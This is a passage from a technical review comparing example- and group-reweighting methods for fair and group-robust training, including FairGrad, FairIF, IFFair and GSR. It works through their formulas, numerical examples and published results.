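where $p_k$ is the group's share of the data and the constants $C$ depend on the fairness notion. For accuracy parity between two groups with error rates $e_A$ and $e_B$, this simplifies to

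$$w_A = p_A - \eta\,(p_A^2+p_B^2)\sum_t (e_B - e_A), \qquad w_B = 1 - w_A,$$

with the sum running over the batches so far.

The lender's model from the first section makes errors on 15% of the 100 applicants in A and 22% of the 50 in B. The initial weights are 0.667 for A and 0.333 for B, and each batch moves about 0.0004 of weight from A to B. If the error gap stayed the same, the weights would be 0.28 and 0.72 after 1,000 batches, and after about 1,700 batches A's weight would drop below zero and training would start to reward errors on A.

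Ren and colleagues rule out negative weights as unstable, but Maheshwari and Perrot allow them and prove that exact accuracy parity sometimes requires them. Suppose one model has error rates of 10% in A and 20% in B, and the most accurate model with equal rates has 22% in both. The unequal model is better for both groups, so it has the lower weighted error under any non-negative weights. The equal model has the lower weighted error only if A's weight is negative and more than a sixth the size of B's. The developer would then get parity by making the model worse for both groups. A variant of FairGrad makes this less likely by allowing a gap up to a chosen limit.

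FairGrad takes little extra time, because it uses only predictions that training has already computed. One pass through face photographs with a ResNet-18 took 31.6 seconds instead of 31.2, and one pass through 200,000 tweets with BERT took 2% longer. On the photographs, the groups were races and the model predicted gender. FairGrad cut the average departure from demographic parity from 0.045 to 0.011, but accuracy fell from 86.9% to 84.0%. When the model predicted age, the departure from equalized odds fell from 0.084 to 0.051, and accuracy fell from 68.7% to 64.9%.

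BiFair, one of FairGrad's competitors, closely resembles FORML because it learns a weight for every example by solving a nested problem with fairness in the outer objective. BiFair did worse than other methods on Adult Income when the target was equal opportunity, and about as well as the others on the tweets. FairGrad generally had the smallest gaps and slightly lower accuracy, but no method was best throughout. For each method, Maheshwari and Perrot chose the fairest model whose validation accuracy was within 3 points of the best, which suits a method that gives up accuracy for fairness.

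*Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* also uses one weight per group, but finds the weights by solving a nested problem:

$$\min_{\lambda}\; \text{Fair}(\theta_\lambda), \qquad \theta_\lambda = \arg\min_\theta \sum_a \lambda_a F_a(\theta),$$

where $F_a$ is the average training loss of group $a$, the weights $\lambda_a$ are non-negative and add up to one, and Fair is any differentiable measure of unfairness. Its algorithm, BADR-GD, updates the model, the weights and an auxiliary vector $v$ together. With $H$ for the Hessian of the weighted loss, the last two updates are

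$$v \leftarrow v - \rho\,(\nabla \text{Fair} + H v), \qquad \lambda_a \leftarrow \lambda_a - \gamma\, \nabla F_a \cdot v,$$

after which the algorithm moves the weights to the nearest values that are non-negative and add up to one.

If $v$ starts at zero, its first update gives $-\rho\,\nabla \text{Fair}$. A group's weight then changes by a multiple of the dot product between the group's average gradient and the fairness gradient, which is an alignment score for the whole group. If the parameters stay fixed, further updates bring $v$ toward $-H^{-1}\nabla \text{Fair}$, and the score becomes the group's influence. BADR-GD thus applies the curvature correction gradually, computing one product with the Hessian per step. The proof of convergence requires strongly convex losses, such as logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters, so it does not cover neural networks. According to the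 paper, the method improved the chosen fairness measure compared with uniform weights, balanced weights and minimising the worst group's loss, without lowering test accuracy. All of these other methods also weight whole groups.

### Influence on the gap between groups

Influence methods are an option when few people have a recorded group. Wang, Wu and He (2022), in *FairIF*, need group labels only for a validation set. They first train an ordinary model to convergence. For each training example $i$, they then estimate $a_i$, the rate at which extra weight on the example widens the gap in the true positive rate on the validation set, and $b_i$, the same rate for the true negative rate. Both come from the influence formula, with a smooth stand-in for each rate as the target. The changes in the weights, $\epsilon_i$, minimise

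$$\Big(d_{+} + \sum_i a_i \epsilon_i\Big)^2 + \Big(d_{-} + \sum_i b_i \epsilon_i\Big)^2 + \lambda \,\|\epsilon\|,$$

where $d_{+}$ and $d_{-}$ are the current gaps in the two rates. A second training run then uses the weights $1/n + \epsilon_i$ from start to finish.

Suppose there is one gap of 0.30, and three training examples have influences of 2, −1 and 0 on it. The smallest changes that close the gap are −0.12, 0.06 and 0, since $2 \times (-0.12) + (-1) \times 0.06 = -0.30$. The weights go from one third each to 0.213, 0.393 and 0.333. A large $\lambda$ shrinks the changes and leaves part of the gap open. The objective allows negative weights, although the penalty makes them less likely.

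The table shows accuracy in per cent and the gap in the true positive rate in percentage points. Each arrow goes from the result with ordinary training to the result with FairIF.

| | Task and groups | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | income, by sex | 69.8 → 69.0 | 30.3 → 26.5 |
| German | credit risk, by sex | 75.5 → 74.7 | 4.1 → 2.4 |
| COMPAS | reoffending, by race | 68.1 → 67.5 | 22.0 → 21.8 |
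| FairFace | gender, by race | 86.7 → 86.6 | 6.1 → 1.1 |
| CelebA | blond hair, by gender | 95.4 → 95.4 | 49.8 → 31.5 |

The published figures behind the apparently large gains on the photographs contradict each other. Wang and colleagues also report the average odds difference, which is half the sum of the gaps in the true positive and true negative rates, so it can't be smaller than half the gap in the true positive rate. For FairIF on CelebA, half that gap is 15.7 points, but the reported average odds difference is 12.2. The FairFace figures have the same problem, by a smaller margin. The Adult result starts from a weak baseline. About a quarter of the people in Adult have a high income, so predicting a low income for everyone would be right about 75% of the time, more often than either model in the table.

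FairIF also needs a sizeable validation set. The gap was 31.5 points with the full CelebA validation set of about 20,000 photographs. With a tenth of it, the gap was 47.5 points, close to the 49.8 of ordinary training, and accuracy fell by 2 points. Blond men make up less than 1% of CelebA, so a tenth of the validation set would contain about 17 of them, and the men's true positive rate depends only on those.

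Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *IFFair*, measure influence on the training data itself, which avoids a trusted set but requires everyone's group. For a training example $z$ and a group $a$, they calculate

$$I_a(z) = \sum_{j \in a} \nabla f_j^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla f_z,$$

which is positive if removing $z$ would raise the group's loss. One variant looks for examples that harm the disadvantaged group and help the other one, and gives them all the same reduced weight. The other variant calculates the difference $D_i = I_0(z_i) - I_1(z_i)$, where group 0 is the disadvantaged one, and lowers the weight of examples with negative differences. Each of these examples gets the weight $1 - \Delta_i$, and the software minimises the total reduction $\sum_i \Delta_i$ subject to

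$$\sum_i D_i \Delta_i \le \lambda_f \sum_{D_i < 0} D_i, \qquad 0 \le \Delta_i \le 1,$$

and to a similar constraint on overall performance. A higher $\lambda_f$ demands more fairness.

If three examples have differences of −4, −3 and −1 and $\lambda_f$ is 0.5, the left-hand side must reach −4, and the smallest total change in the weights that achieves this is to delete the first example and leave the others alone. A linear problem with two such constraints always has an optimal solution in which at most two weights lie strictly between 0 and 1. In practice, then, the method mostly selects examples to delete, although Yang and colleagues present this variant as a way to adjust weights finely. Deleting examples may be an advantage, since Zhai and colleagues' result about weights losing their effect does not apply to weights of zero.

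At the minimum of an ordinary training loss without a penalty, the gradients of all examples add up to zero, so the summed gradients of two groups are exact opposites. When influence is measured on the training data, every example that helps one group therefore harms the other by the same amount, to first order.

Yang and colleagues tested IFFair on seven datasets with four measures of unfairness. With logistic regression, the second variant more than halved the unfairness in 19 of the 28 combinations of dataset and measure. With a small neural network, they calculated influence for the last layer only and compared the second variant with weights inversely proportional to the frequency of each combination of group and label. IFFair was less unfair in 17 of the 28 cases and more accurate on all seven datasets. On LSAC, a dataset about law students, its accuracy was 90.7%, compared with 77.1%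 for the frequency weights.

This comparison uses a harsher scheme than Kamiran and Calders's. Weights of $1/P(a,y)$ make positive and negative labels equally common, which lowers accuracy wherever one label is rare. Kamiran and Calders's formula preserves the overall share of positives.

Influence can also guide other repairs. Yao and Liu (2023), in *On the Cause of Unfairness*, estimate how a fairness measure would change if a training example had another label or came from another group. They replace the example's gradient in the influence formula with the difference between its gradient and that of the altered example. Changing the label requires computing one more gradient. Changing the group also requires first generating a plausible version of the person as a member of the other group, which is much harder to check.

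### The influence and the one-step score compared

*Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares the two scores most directly. Its method, GSR, aims to improve worst-group accuracy and computes influence exactly by limiting the calculation to the network's last layer.

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on 90% of the training data.
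2. Freeze everything except the last layer, and fit that layer to the other 10% with the current example weights and a penalty on large parameters.
3. Calculate each group's loss on a trusted set with group labels, and the influence of every example in the 10% on each group's loss.
4. Combine the influences, with larger coefficients for groups with higher losses.
5. Move the weights against the combined influence, set negative ones to zero, divide by the sum and return to item 2.

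The loop runs 50 or 100 times. Fitting the last layer with a penalty is a strictly convex problem, so the conditions of the influence formula hold. Setting aside 10% of the data also matters, because otherwise the network would already have fitted those examples and their weights would make little difference.

The coefficients in item 4 carry over from round to round. Each round multiplies a group's coefficient by $e^{\text{loss}/\tau}$ and rescales all coefficients to sum to one. If two groups have losses of 0.2 and 0.5 and $\tau$ is 0.1, the coefficients are 0.05 and 0.95 after one round and 0.002 and 0.998 after two. The target soon resembles the worst-group target, but it changes more gradually when a different group comes to have the highest loss.

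Qiao and colleagues also ran GSR without the Hessian, a change that turns the influence into the alignment score. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent on two image datasets and two text datasets. MAPLE is an earlier method that uses the one-step score to reweight the data for the whole network. DFR retrains the last layer on validation data with an equal number of examples from each group and doesn't learn example weights.

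| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 | 60.8 |
| MAPLE | 91.7 | 88.0 | 72.7 | 64.1 | 79.1 |
| GSR without Hessian | 87.5 | 86.3 | 74.7 | 68.9 | 79.4 |
| DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 | 81.5 |
| GSR | 92.9 | 87.0 | 78.5 | 71.7 | 82.5 |

The Hessian added 3.2 points on average and helped on every dataset. This is expected because GSR's weights stay fixed while the last layer trains to convergence. The version without the Hessian had higher average accuracy over all examples on every dataset, for example 97.7% against 94.9% on Waterbirds. Its models therefore fell between ordinary training and GSR on both measures, so part of the difference may be that its weights had moved less.

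Most of the improvement over ordinary training did not require learned weights, since DFR used the same group labels and came within a point of GSR on average. DFR beat GSR on CelebA, tied with it on Waterbirds, and trailed it on the two text datasets. GSR was more useful when the network's first training included no minority-group examples. In that setting it reached 74.2% on MultiNLI, against 66.9% for DFR, although DFR led by 1.3 points on Waterbirds.

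GSR also worked well when some labels were wrong. Qiao and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the labels in the 10% of the data whose weights were learned, and left the trusted labels correct. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, and on Waterbirds nearly all the mislabelled minority images ended up with weights close to zero.

To see what happens beyond the last layer, Qiao and colleagues trained a tiny network of about 5,000 parameters on coloured digits. Worst-group accuracy was 94.1% with an accurate Hessian for the whole network, 91.9% with the one-step score, 81.2% with ordinary training, and 80.2% with an approximation of the Hessian that takes less computation. Using the accurate Hessian took about 100 times as long as ordinary training, and using the one-step score took about 10 times as long.

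The low-compute approximation was Koh and Liang's recursion with 1,000 iterations and no repeats. FairIF uses the same estimator, averaged over repeats, for much larger networks, so the accuracy of its influence estimates is an open question. For a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, Qiao and colleagues found that one weight update would take 3.6 hours with the recursion and 18 hours with a more accurate solver. GSR's entire second stage took under five minutes on the same dataset.

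### Requirements and missing comparisons

The next table lists what each method needs. One-step weights stand for methods such as FORML.

| | Group labels | Training | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step weights | Trusted set | One run, each step 3 to 6 times as long | None |
| Kamiran and Calders | All training data | One ordinary run | None |
| FairGrad | All training data | One run, about 2% longer for large networks | None |
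| BADR-GD | All training data | One run | One Hessian product per step |
| FairIF | Validation set | Two runs | Inverse Hessian, approximate |
| IFFair | All training data | Two runs | Inverse Hessian, last layer only for networks |
| GSR | Trusted set and a separate validation set | One run, then 50 to 100 fits of the last layer | Inverse Hessian of the last layer, exact |

A developer who knows everyone's group should probably start with the membership weights, because they take almost no computation. Whether they help depends partly on the goal. In November 2025 Saini and Hernandez tested the weights from their genetic algorithm on eleven public datasets. The weights beat both equal weights and weights from group and label counts on the most datasets when the search aimed at accuracy and demographic parity. One likely reason is that weights act much like separate approval thresholds for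 the groups, as in the example with 80% and 20%. Moving a threshold changes the approval rate directly but doesn't help the model tell good applicants from bad ones.

When the training data has no group labels, the choice is between one-step weights and influence weights such as those of FairIF and GSR. The experiments do not show which is better, because the papers on FairIF, IFFair, FairGrad and GSR do not compare their methods with that of Ren et al. or with FORML. MAPLE comes closest to such a comparison, but it computes the one-step score at the end of training and then trains again. Its results, like GSR's lead over the version without the Hessian, are therefore evidence about weights kept across batches and provide little evidence about weights that change with every batch.

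Readers also cannot compare the published figures across papers. On CelebA, FORML was tested on predicting attractiveness and FairIF on predicting blond hair. On Adult Income, logistic regression with ordinary training reached 69.8% accuracy in the FairIF paper and 82.6% in the IFFair paper, a difference many times larger than either method's effect on accuracy. The closest test of a one-step fairness method against membership weights is still FORML's comparison with weights based on group size on CelebA.
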